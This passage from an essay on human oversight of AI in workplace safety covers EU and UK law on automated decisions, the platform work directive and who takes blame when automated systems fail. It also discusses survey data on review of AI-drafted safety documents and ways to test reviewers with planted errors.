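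Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, read the case as being about the person at the bank, who appeared to decide but considered only the score. The ruling itself was about the agency. Their reading still explains why the score carried so much legal weight, because a person who looks only at a number adds nothing that a simple rule couldn't.

Suppose a vendor's software gives each forklift driver a risk score, and the site manager takes anyone who scores above 80 off driving, so they lose a pay supplement. If the manager almost always follows the score, Article 22 probably applies even though the manager signs off. A manager who watches the clips, talks to the driver and sometimes keeps a high-scoring driver on the job is making a separate decision. The vendor could share responsibility, as SCHUFA did, depending partly on whether it acts for itself or only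 processes data for the employer.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". But both laws apply only to personal data. The AI draft for the loading bay describes trucks and walkways and names nobody, so neither law covers it, even if the manager reads it carelessly.

### Human review in platform work

The most detailed EU rules on human review are in the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who get their work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. There are about 43 million of these workers, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive's main rights are information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions, and a way to contest those decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine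 gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

The rules for platforms are stricter than anything in Article 26. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must reply to a worker's request for review within two weeks. It must also have enough staff for oversight, with the authority to override the system and protection from dismissal for doing so. Without that protection, an overseer who keeps overruling a profitable system risks being dismissed.

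The Directive also requires platforms to evaluate how their automated systems affect accident risks and mental health, and forbids them to use those systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. A rider whose app sets impossible delivery times would have a good argument under this rule. The Directive covers only platforms, so it would not protect a warehouse loader whose employer uses similar software.

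Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put all this into national law, and *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four missed the date. Simet and Bacciarelli name Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, and say that about half of the others were still debating bills on 1 December. The fourth is apparently Lithuania, judging by the countries listed with *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

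The delay matters because a directive normally binds private companies only through national law. In most of the EU, a rider can't yet sue a platform under the Directive alone, and has to rely on the GDPR and any existing national rules.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when something goes wrong in an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this because the person protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

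Chiodo and colleagues use the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying her, and it warned the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors brought criminal charges against the operator but not Uber.

The Uber operator had been looking down for about six seconds, and someone watching the road might have braked in time. Uber settled with the victim's family, so it faced some consequences. But the company had designed a job in which a person had nothing to do for long periods and then had to react instantly, which decades of automation research had shown people do badly.

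Their other example, the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, involved no AI but is closer to ordinary safety work. The alarm system sent the message "fire" without the exact location. An employee on his third day phoned a guard, who climbed to the wrong attic. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. Chiodo and colleagues blame the incomplete message, the lack of training and support, and a procedure that required a six-minute climb before anyone could confirm a fire, though an investigator could have blamed the guard or the new employee.

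Workplace safety law protects the reviewer somewhat better than the Uber case suggests. Under the Framework Directive, workers must take reasonable care, but this doesn't reduce the employer's responsibility. After the death at the loading bay, the company paid the fine. But British prosecutors can also charge individual employees and managers, and these rules don't stop a firm from quietly disciplining whoever signed the assessment.

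The vendor may be liable too. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person can claim compensation if a defect caused the injury, and the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by showing that somebody else's mistake contributed. That should make it harder for a vendor to avoid liability because a manager signed off on the assessment. The directive works best for defects like a failed brake. If a risk assessment leaves out a hazard, the injured worker would have trouble proving that the software was defective and hadn't just been given poor information.

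### Involvement and traceability

Chiodo and colleagues argue that designers face a trade-off between involving a person fully and knowing afterwards who was responsible. They start from the oracle machine, an idea in the theory of computation. It is a program that can pause to ask an outside source a question, and here that source is the person. A question counts as real only if different answers could lead to different results, and the power to stop the program doesn't count.

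| Role of the person | Real questions | At the loading bay |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The manager can only accept or reject the finished draft |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The manager chooses between a barrier, a banksman and a one-way system |
| Involved interaction | Several, with no fixed limit | The AI asks who crosses the yard and why, then revises the draft after each answer |

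If $x$ is the information about the site, $h$ the person's judgment and $y$ the result, the three roles are

$$y = T(x), \qquad y = h(q(x)), \qquad y = T^{h}(x)$$

With trivial monitoring, the program $T$ produces the same result whoever is watching. With an endpoint action, the program turns the case into a single question $q(x)$, and the person's answer is the result. With involved interaction, written $T^h$, the program can consult the person repeatedly, and each question can depend on earlier answers.

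Involved interaction gives the person the most influence and the best chance of noticing a problem early, but it also makes errors harder to trace. If the manager's third answer led the AI to drop a question about pedestrians, both contributed to the omission. Endpoint actions are easier to trace because one person made one choice, but that person may understand little of what came before it. Chiodo and colleagues describe this as a conflict between responsibility and explainability. More precisely, people understand the system better as they become more involved, but outsiders find it harder to tell what each person contributed.

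Chiodo and colleagues call the trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong. They show mathematically that more questions create more possible paths, but a log records the path the program actually took. They reply that even a complete log may not show which input caused the error. That is convincing for a long conversation with a chatbot, but much less so for a list of hazards. If a manager saves a dated list before seeing the AI's, anyone can check later whether the pedestrians were on the manager's list, the AI's, both or neither. Human-first review therefore gives the manager a substantial role and still leaves a clear record.

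When it is impossible to say who caused an error, Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases. Workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, often couldn't prove which of several employers had exposed them to the fibres that caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each negligent employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. Within months, Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one of those employers.

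Sharing liability among the vendor, the employer and the reviewer would be fairer than making the reviewer carry all of it, although each share would be hard to measure. A court can count the years someone worked for each employer, but it has no similar unit for how much a poor interface or an overloaded manager added to the risk. Parliament's solution may suit injured workers better, since they could claim from the employer and leave it to recover part of the money from the vendor.

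### Whether a named signature makes people check

There is a good argument for putting one person's name on an assessment. Someone who will have to explain a mistake has a reason to look for it before signing, and to refuse to sign if there hasn't been time to look. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, three American legal scholars cited by Chiodo and colleagues, think human sign-off may be crucial to safety. In the United States, when OSHA requires a hazard assessment for protective equipment, the employer must already keep a written certificate naming the person who certified the assessment.

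Some evidence supports this. Students in Skitka's study made more errors when they felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility. But this was only a correlation, and ordering them to verify the aid's directions made no significant difference.

The incentive also works only for errors the signatory can find. A manager who has never seen the yard won't learn that people cross it just by worrying more about prosecution. The manager can refuse to sign, demand a site visit, or add every precaution that comes to mind. Refusing to sign or demanding a visit is useful if the firm then provides time. Adding every precaution produces the long assessments that people stop reading.

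It matters a great deal who signs. If a firm makes only a junior adviser sign, the blame falls on someone who can't change the delivery schedule or pay for a barrier. If the site director signs as well, the pressure also reaches someone who can do both. The ETUC similarly says that responsibility for machines should stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy them. A signature would also be worth more if the person recorded what they did, for instance that they stood in the yard at a quarter to eight and spoke to two drivers. An inspector can check that statement, and it is hard to make honestly without leaving the desk.

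## Conditions for real oversight inside a firm, and how to test them

A signature is valuable when the signer has visited the yard, but in some firms nobody may be checking AI drafts at all. In September 2026, TRADESAFE, an American supplier of safety equipment, surveyed workers about whether anyone independently reviews AI-written safety documents before use, and the answers varied greatly depending on who was asked.

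### Whether anyone checks

Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) describes the survey, which covered 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. The percentages are based on different groups of respondents, and readers have to guess what some of those groups are.

| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
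| AI helps write safety documents | 51% | The 399 who could see how documents are made, so about 203 people |
| AI outputs are independently reviewed before use | 49% | Not stated, but probably the 203 who reported AI use |
| Had seen an AI-written safety document with an error | 36% | Apparently all 514 |
| Had seen an adverse outcome linked to such an error | 20% | Apparently all 514 |
| Workplace has a formal policy on who is accountable for errors | 18% | Apparently all 514 |

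The missing base matters most for the 49% who reported reviews. If it is the 203 people who reported any use of AI, only about half of the workplaces that use AI check it. If it were all 399 respondents, about 196 people would have reported reviews, so nearly every workplace that uses AI would be checking it.

The error figure is also odd. Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026) gives it as a share of the workers surveyed, which makes 185 people, nearly as many as knew that their organisation used AI. Errors may be close to universal, or some people may have blamed AI for a vague instruction that a colleague wrote. Near misses were the most common adverse outcome (11%), and 3% of respondents reported a serious injury. These figures rely on workers' own judgments of the cause.

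Company leaders reported independent review more often (74%) than supervisors and managers (52%), frontline workers (36%) and safety professionals (23%). The last figure is the most worrying, since one would expect safety professionals to do the reviewing. Herbert Post, a vice president of TRADESAFE, suggests in EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) that leaders presume someone checked the document, while the people closest to the task may know that nobody did. That is plausible, but a safety adviser who prompts the AI and then corrects the result may not call that "independent". The respondents also worked for different firms, so the gap doesn't prove that any leader was wrong.

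A firm can test its oversight in an afternoon by picking five recent AI-drafted documents and separately asking the director, the supervisor, the safety adviser and a worker who checked each one.

TRADESAFE also ran a small experiment on blame. It showed all respondents a faulty safety procedure and told each of them, at random, that a person had written it, that an AI had drafted it and somebody had then checked it, or that an AI had drafted it and nobody had checked it. When the unchecked draft caused a serious injury, 28% of respondents held company leaders responsible, 28% the safety department, and only 9% the employee who had handled it. The combined share blaming leaders or the safety department was 56%, compared with 49% when a person had written the procedure and 39% when somebody had checked the AI's draft.

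The sizes of the three groups are not public. If they were equal, with about 171 people each, the 17-point difference between the two AI versions is probably real (95% interval roughly 7 to 27 points). The 7-point difference between the unreviewed AI draft and the human-written procedure could be due to chance.

Respondents blamed the firm less when a reviewer had missed the mistake than when there was no reviewer. A firm therefore has a reason to add a review even if it catches nothing. Most workers (78%) also said they trust a document more when a qualified person has reviewed it. If the reviewer only skimmed it, that trust makes a step missing from the document more dangerous, because workers have less reason to question what they read.

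### Knowledge of the job and access to the site

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Sarah Sterz and colleagues that an effective overseer needs four things: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own conduct (which tiredness weakens), and the intention to do the job properly. These are hard to audit directly. A safety manager can more easily check for six practical conditions: knowledge of the job, access to the site and its data, time, authority, independence from production targets, and feedback.

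A reviewer who doesn't know the job corrects the wording and leaves the steps as the AI wrote them. SafetyNow's *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?* gives an invented but realistic example in which a company investigates an accident and finds that its AI-written procedure left out stored pneumatic pressure. Compressed air left in a machine can move a part after someone has cut the power. The procedure read well, but nobody from maintenance had reviewed it. A mechanic who had worked on that machine would probably have asked about the air.

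A firm can check whether reviewers know the work by recording when each one last did or watched the job. It can also count how many of 50 past corrections changed a hazard or a control and how many changed only the wording. If nearly all changed only the wording, either the drafts are excellent or the reviewers don't know enough to find fault with them.

A reviewer may know loading bays in general but have no access to the one being assessed. A sign of this is that their comments only concern what is already in the draft. Firms can measure access by the share of corrections that rest on something outside the draft, such as a conversation with a driver, a near-miss report or a walk across the yard. They can also count site visits, but the timing matters, because a visit at 11:00 won't show who crosses at 7:45. For risk scores, access means being able to open the underlying reports and see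 whether a department is dangerous or just reports more.

### Time

Faas and colleagues ran workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had grading experience. Working in four groups of three, the participants had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a human overseer. Most set out to regrade everything themselves, but later said this was unachievable. They described feeling frustrated, bored or useless.

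Participants then suggested checking only some of the answers, either those with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse, or borderline cases, where an error could make a student fail. Some preferred the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. A safety adviser short of time may likewise check the office assessment carefully because it is easy. The workshops were about how people approach the task, so they don't show which strategy catches the most errors.

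When the groups designed their own software, two of them left out an accept-or-reject decision for each test to avoid drawing people back into grading everything. In safety work, omitting that decision would be risky for fatal hazards, which somebody should check every time, but it makes sense for a long list of minor ones.

When reviewers lack time, the software's records show them approving assessments faster than they could read them. At 250 words a minute, a 3,000-word assessment takes 12 minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it after two minutes has not read all of it. A slow approval doesn't prove that the reviewer read it, because the document may have been open while they did something else.

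Averages can also mislead, because a safety adviser whose AI handles the routine assessments will need more time for each of the others. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the record of an American workshop, Cristina Banks describes a similar problem at a call centre that automated its easy calls. The staff were left with only difficult calls, without the breaks that easy ones had given them, and their stress increased.

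*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends matching oversight to risk, with checks afterwards for administrative tasks and stronger control beforehand for treatment decisions. A safety department could similarly check only a sample of AI-written meeting notes and use the time saved for closer oversight of higher-risk areas such as the loading bay.

### Authority and independence from production targets

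Some overseers can see a problem but cannot act on it. At the same American workshop, the engineer Missy Cummings described a case in which people could oversee autonomous vehicles but could not intervene to prevent a crash. The equivalent in an office is an objection that is noted in the margin but does not stop the deliveries.

A reviewer may also have authority on paper but be afraid to use it, which a job description would not show. *Applying ethics to AI in the workplace* (Cebulla, Szpak and colleagues, 2022), an Australian study, warns that employees may not dare to contradict a machine's prediction when it conflicts with their professional judgement. Amy Edmondson, who studies how people speak up at work, gave the American workshop three reasons people stay silent about safety: hierarchy, fear of seeming incompetent, and fear of being seen as negative.

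A firm can record how often reviewers stopped or changed a job, how long managers took to respond, and how often managers overruled the reviewers. It is suspicious if a site with many near misses has no stops in a year. The firm can also hold a drill in which a reviewer asks for a stop on an ordinary delivery day and someone times how long the trucks keep moving. What happened to the last person who stopped a job is probably as important as any of these numbers, because everyone on site will know about it.

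Production targets also weaken authority, though less obviously. A site manager whose bonus depends on trucks unloaded per hour loses money by insisting on a banksman. Safety targets can backfire too, because rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents, as Banks pointed out. A reviewer judged on a clean record has the same temptation. A firm can check for these effects by comparing approval times and corrections in its busiest weeks with those in quiet ones. If corrections fall by half every December although the drafts are just as bad, the pressure is affecting the reviews.

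A reviewer at head office is more independent because they are under less pressure to meet targets, but they also see less of the work in the yard. In a firm of 12 people, the manager who reviews the assessment also runs the deliveries, and reorganising won't separate the two jobs. Two small firms could review each other's worst hazards, or a firm could pay an outside adviser to review only those.

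*How to make AI healthier and safer for workers*, guidance from the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research institute, recommends sharing responsibility, for example through an AI committee. Post wants a named person to sign each document and answer for it. A firm can do both if the committee decides where AI is used and how fast the work may go, and the named person answers for the document. A committee can also protect a reviewer who keeps finding expensive problems.

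### Feedback, and what the work is like

Reviewers who never learn what happened to their corrections have little chance to improve and little reason to try. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors over three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant for a statistics course. They used action research, studying a real workplace while trying to improve it. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with 159 students, and each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week alongside their teaching.

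The tutors found the workload manageable but disliked the repetition and not knowing whether their comments changed anything. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", and the task came up less and less in their weekly meetings. The researchers used the comments only once, in the ninth week, to revise the assistant's instructions, because the lecturer had wanted to check the quality of the comments first.

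At that point the researchers also added new features to the tutors' software. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting cases with each other. In questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors rated mastery, which covers clear goals and feedback on their work, higher than before, and the eighth tutor's rating didn't change. But they remained unsure whether their work mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that better software can't replace a working link between a correction and its effect. Eight tutors are too few for statistics, they had only about three weeks with the new features, and the study didn't measure how many errors they caught. Still, it is one of the few studies of oversight in people's everyday jobs.

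The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed that they had judged the same behaviour to be a problem in one conversation and the opposite in another. Someone in charge has to set the standard, or each reviewer will make up their own. In a safety department, one adviser may delete "slippery surface in rain" as trivial while another insists on keeping it, and the AI's settings can't satisfy both.

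Accidents are rare, so reviewers of risk assessments get little feedback. A firm can give them more by tracing each near miss back to the assessment and telling the reviewer whether the assessment listed the hazard, who added it and whether anyone removed it. The firm can then measure what share of near misses it traced and how long reviewers waited for the feedback. Tracing requires old versions of the assessment. According to a Michigan Tech presentation on AI in safety work, public AI tools leave no trace of versions and sources, while private installations can record them.

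### Why a low override rate proves little

A firm could meet all six conditions and still not know whether its reviewers catch errors. Asking people doesn't settle the question. Safety+Health's *NSC and Wolters Kluwer Enablon explore use of AI in safety* reports that more than 80% of survey respondents thought their organisation was mostly or fully ready to deploy AI, but they were rating themselves.

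The easiest number to get is the override rate, the share of AI outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, because the software usually logs it. In the notation of the earlier formula for accuracy after review, the override rate is

$$O = ar + (1-a)c$$

where $a$ is still the AI's accuracy, $r$ the share of right outputs spoiled and $c$ the share of wrong outputs corrected. One known number can't determine three unknown ones. In the following invented cases, a reviewer goes through 1,000 lines of AI-written assessments, and any change to a wrong line fixes it.

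| Case | Wrong lines at first | Wrong lines corrected | Right lines spoiled | Override rate | Wrong lines after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, alert reviewer | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 4 |
| Poor AI, passive reviewer | 200 | 20 | 0 | 2% | 180 |
| Poor AI, random changes | 200 | 4 | 16 | 2% | 212 |

The log looks the same in all three cases. A falling rate is just as hard to interpret, because the AI may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped looking. Both can happen at once, as with the recruiters who read applications less carefully when their AI was better.

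Override rates also tend to miss a reviewer's most valuable contribution, which is adding what the draft left out. If a reviewer adds the people who cross the yard to a draft risk assessment that omitted them, a log that counts only changes to existing lines won't record the addition.

The rate can still help a firm compare its reviewers. If the firm assigns drafts from the same tool at random, each reviewer should receive about the same number of errors. When one changes 8% of lines and another 0.5%, the firm should find out why, although the numbers don't show which reviewer is doing the job better. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists edits, overrides and rejections as evidence on how AI performs in clinics, but alongside explicit ratings, later actions and measures of workload and quality.

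To find out how many errors got through, a firm needs a second person to assess the same jobs without seeing the approved version. This is the best check on real errors, but it is slow. If the AI gets 2% of lines wrong, the second person has to work through about 1,000 lines to find 20 errors.

### A test with planted errors

Planting errors is quicker because the firm knows where they are. Airport security has long used software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners afterwards whether they caught them. The healthcare researchers Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend testing how people respond to incorrect AI advice, both before introducing a system and after the workflow changes. They would measure how often people follow wrong advice, how often they override the system and how long checking takes, against limits set in advance. They acknowledge that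 nobody has validated their scheme in practice, and results from planted-error tests in safety departments are hard to find.

Suppose a firm takes AI drafts for ten jobs on its own sites. Two experienced people correct the drafts and then plant 20 errors among 100 lines. Some errors are visible on the page, such as a safety standard that doesn't exist. Others are visible only to somebody who knows the site, such as a missing source of compressed air. A reviewer who finds 12 of the 20 has a detection rate of 60%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

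$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat{p} = 0.6$, $n = 20$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the range is about 39% to 78%. The firm can be fairly sure that the reviewer isn't just signing and that they would miss more than a fifth of errors like these, but it can't tell whether they would catch more or less than half.

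If the reviewer takes a course and then finds 16 of 20 new errors, the improvement could easily be luck. To have a good chance of detecting a real rise from 60% to 80%, the firm would need about 80 planted errors in each round. A small firm could reach that number only by combining results over several years or with other firms. The interval also assumes that the errors are independent, so it is too narrow if a reviewer misses four of them because they all concern electricity.

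It is often more useful to know which errors the reviewer missed than how many. If the reviewer found nine of the ten errors visible on the page but only three of the ten that required knowledge of the site, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The remedy would be site visits rather than a course on automation bias, which would probably do little.

A reviewer who rejects every line would find all 20 errors, so the test must also count how many of the 80 correct lines the reviewer wrongly changes. If the reviewer wrongly changes eight, $r$ is 10% and $c/r$ is 6. By the earlier formula, this reviewer improves overall accuracy only if the AI gets fewer than about 86% of lines right. That formula counts all errors equally, so the firm should also look at which eight errors the reviewer missed. One missed reversing truck would make the result bad even if the other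 seven were trip hazards.

### Realism, fairness and live use

People who know they are being tested check more carefully than usual, and when a fifth of the lines contain errors, they soon learn that checking turns them up. The 60% therefore probably overstates the same reviewer's everyday performance. A more realistic test puts one or two errors a month into the normal flow of drafts, at the usual time of day and with the usual backlog. The errors should resemble those the AI makes, so a firm can start with ones it has already caught. It also has to invent harder ones, because its reviewers have shown that they can find the first kind.

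Secret tests can easily make staff feel spied on. Tara Behrend, a psychologist at the American workshop, described students training with an AI-based surgical system who feared it would record their mistakes. They performed unnaturally, and the training became less effective. Reviewers who fear a bad score may flag everything, which would ruin the test and lengthen every risk assessment.

A reasonable compromise is to announce the programme but not the dates, agree the rules with worker representatives, and tell each reviewer the result soon afterwards. Managers should see results for the team and use them to change workloads and access before they question anyone's ability. If someone missed eight errors while approving twelve drafts in a morning, the firm should first reduce the workload. Two competent people also need to agree beforehand that each planted error is an error. Otherwise the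 firm is only testing whether the reviewer shares its opinions, which was the tutors' complaint about their own task.

The firm must never let a planted error reach a worker. The safest method is to plant errors in copies of drafts for finished or unscheduled jobs. If the errors go into the normal workflow, the software should block publication until a second person, who holds the list of planted errors, has confirmed that every one is removed. The firm also has to keep the altered drafts out of the records the AI later learns from. For camera alerts, supervisors can watch recorded clips, and nobody should switch off a working sensor to see who notices.

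New software can go through a similar trial before anyone relies on it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes "silent deployment", in which the AI runs and logs its outputs without showing them to decision-makers. A firm could run a drafting tool this way for three months while its staff write assessments as usual, then compare the tool's drafts with theirs. This measures the AI's errors but not whether a reviewer would catch them, so the firm still needs the planted-error test.

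The same test can show which of the six conditions is missing. The firm could randomly choose half the reviewers to get either twice the time or an hour on site before they read the draft. If detection rises clearly with the site visit but not with the extra time, the firm knows to spend money on site visits. It could compare human-first with AI-first review in the same way. Safety departments now have to rely on evidence from hospitals for that comparison, and this test would give them their own.

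### Where review belongs in the hierarchy of controls

A reviewer who does well in a test will still miss things. Human review works only if somebody pays attention every time, so it belongs with training, speed limits and banksmen among the administrative measures, the second-weakest level of the hierarchy of controls. This is partly an analogy, because the hierarchy ranks measures against hazards and a reviewer protects against errors in a document. But review has the same weakness, so a firm shouldn't use it as the main protection where it can remove the hazard or put a guard around it.

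Suppose a company has 50 depots and its AI omits pedestrians from the assessments for ten of them. Reviewers who catch 60% of such omissions would leave four depots with no measure to protect pedestrians, though given the uncertainty in the test, the number could be anywhere from two to six. If the company instead requires a barrier between pedestrians and reversing trucks before any depot opens, all ten depots will have one whatever their assessments omit.

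Some protection can go into the software that directs the work. A fixed limit on the loading rate protects loaders even when the supervisor is too busy to question the schedule. A field for the date of the last site visit is much weaker protection, because anyone can type in a date.

Cebulla and colleagues note that safety rules work best when the cause and the remedy are directly connected, as when a firm puts a fence around a robot. They work less well for the psychological harm that monitoring or loss of control can cause. A firm can eliminate sources of this harm by not collecting the data or not setting individual targets. However, Cebulla and colleagues also note that such effects are hardest to detect early, when changing the system still costs little. That is a good reason to involve the affected workers before the purchase.

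A safety professional could object that human review belongs before the hierarchy of controls, because noticing a hazard takes judgement. The hierarchy only ranks measures against hazards that somebody has already noticed.

The reply is right about finding hazards, since a barrier on the wrong side of the yard would not have helped the warehouseman. But this supports sending someone into the yard at the start much more than it supports having a manager approve a finished draft at the end. Everyone in the trade also knows about many serious hazards already, such as reversing trucks, unguarded blades and stored pressure. A firm can deal with these through standing rules on design and equipment, which leaves its reviewers more time for hazards specific to the site.

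Judgement is still necessary after the barriers are up. The barriers at the loading bay lead pedestrians to one crossing because it is on the way to the offices. If the company moves the personnel office, people will look for a shorter way across, and somebody has to notice before a truck hits one of them.
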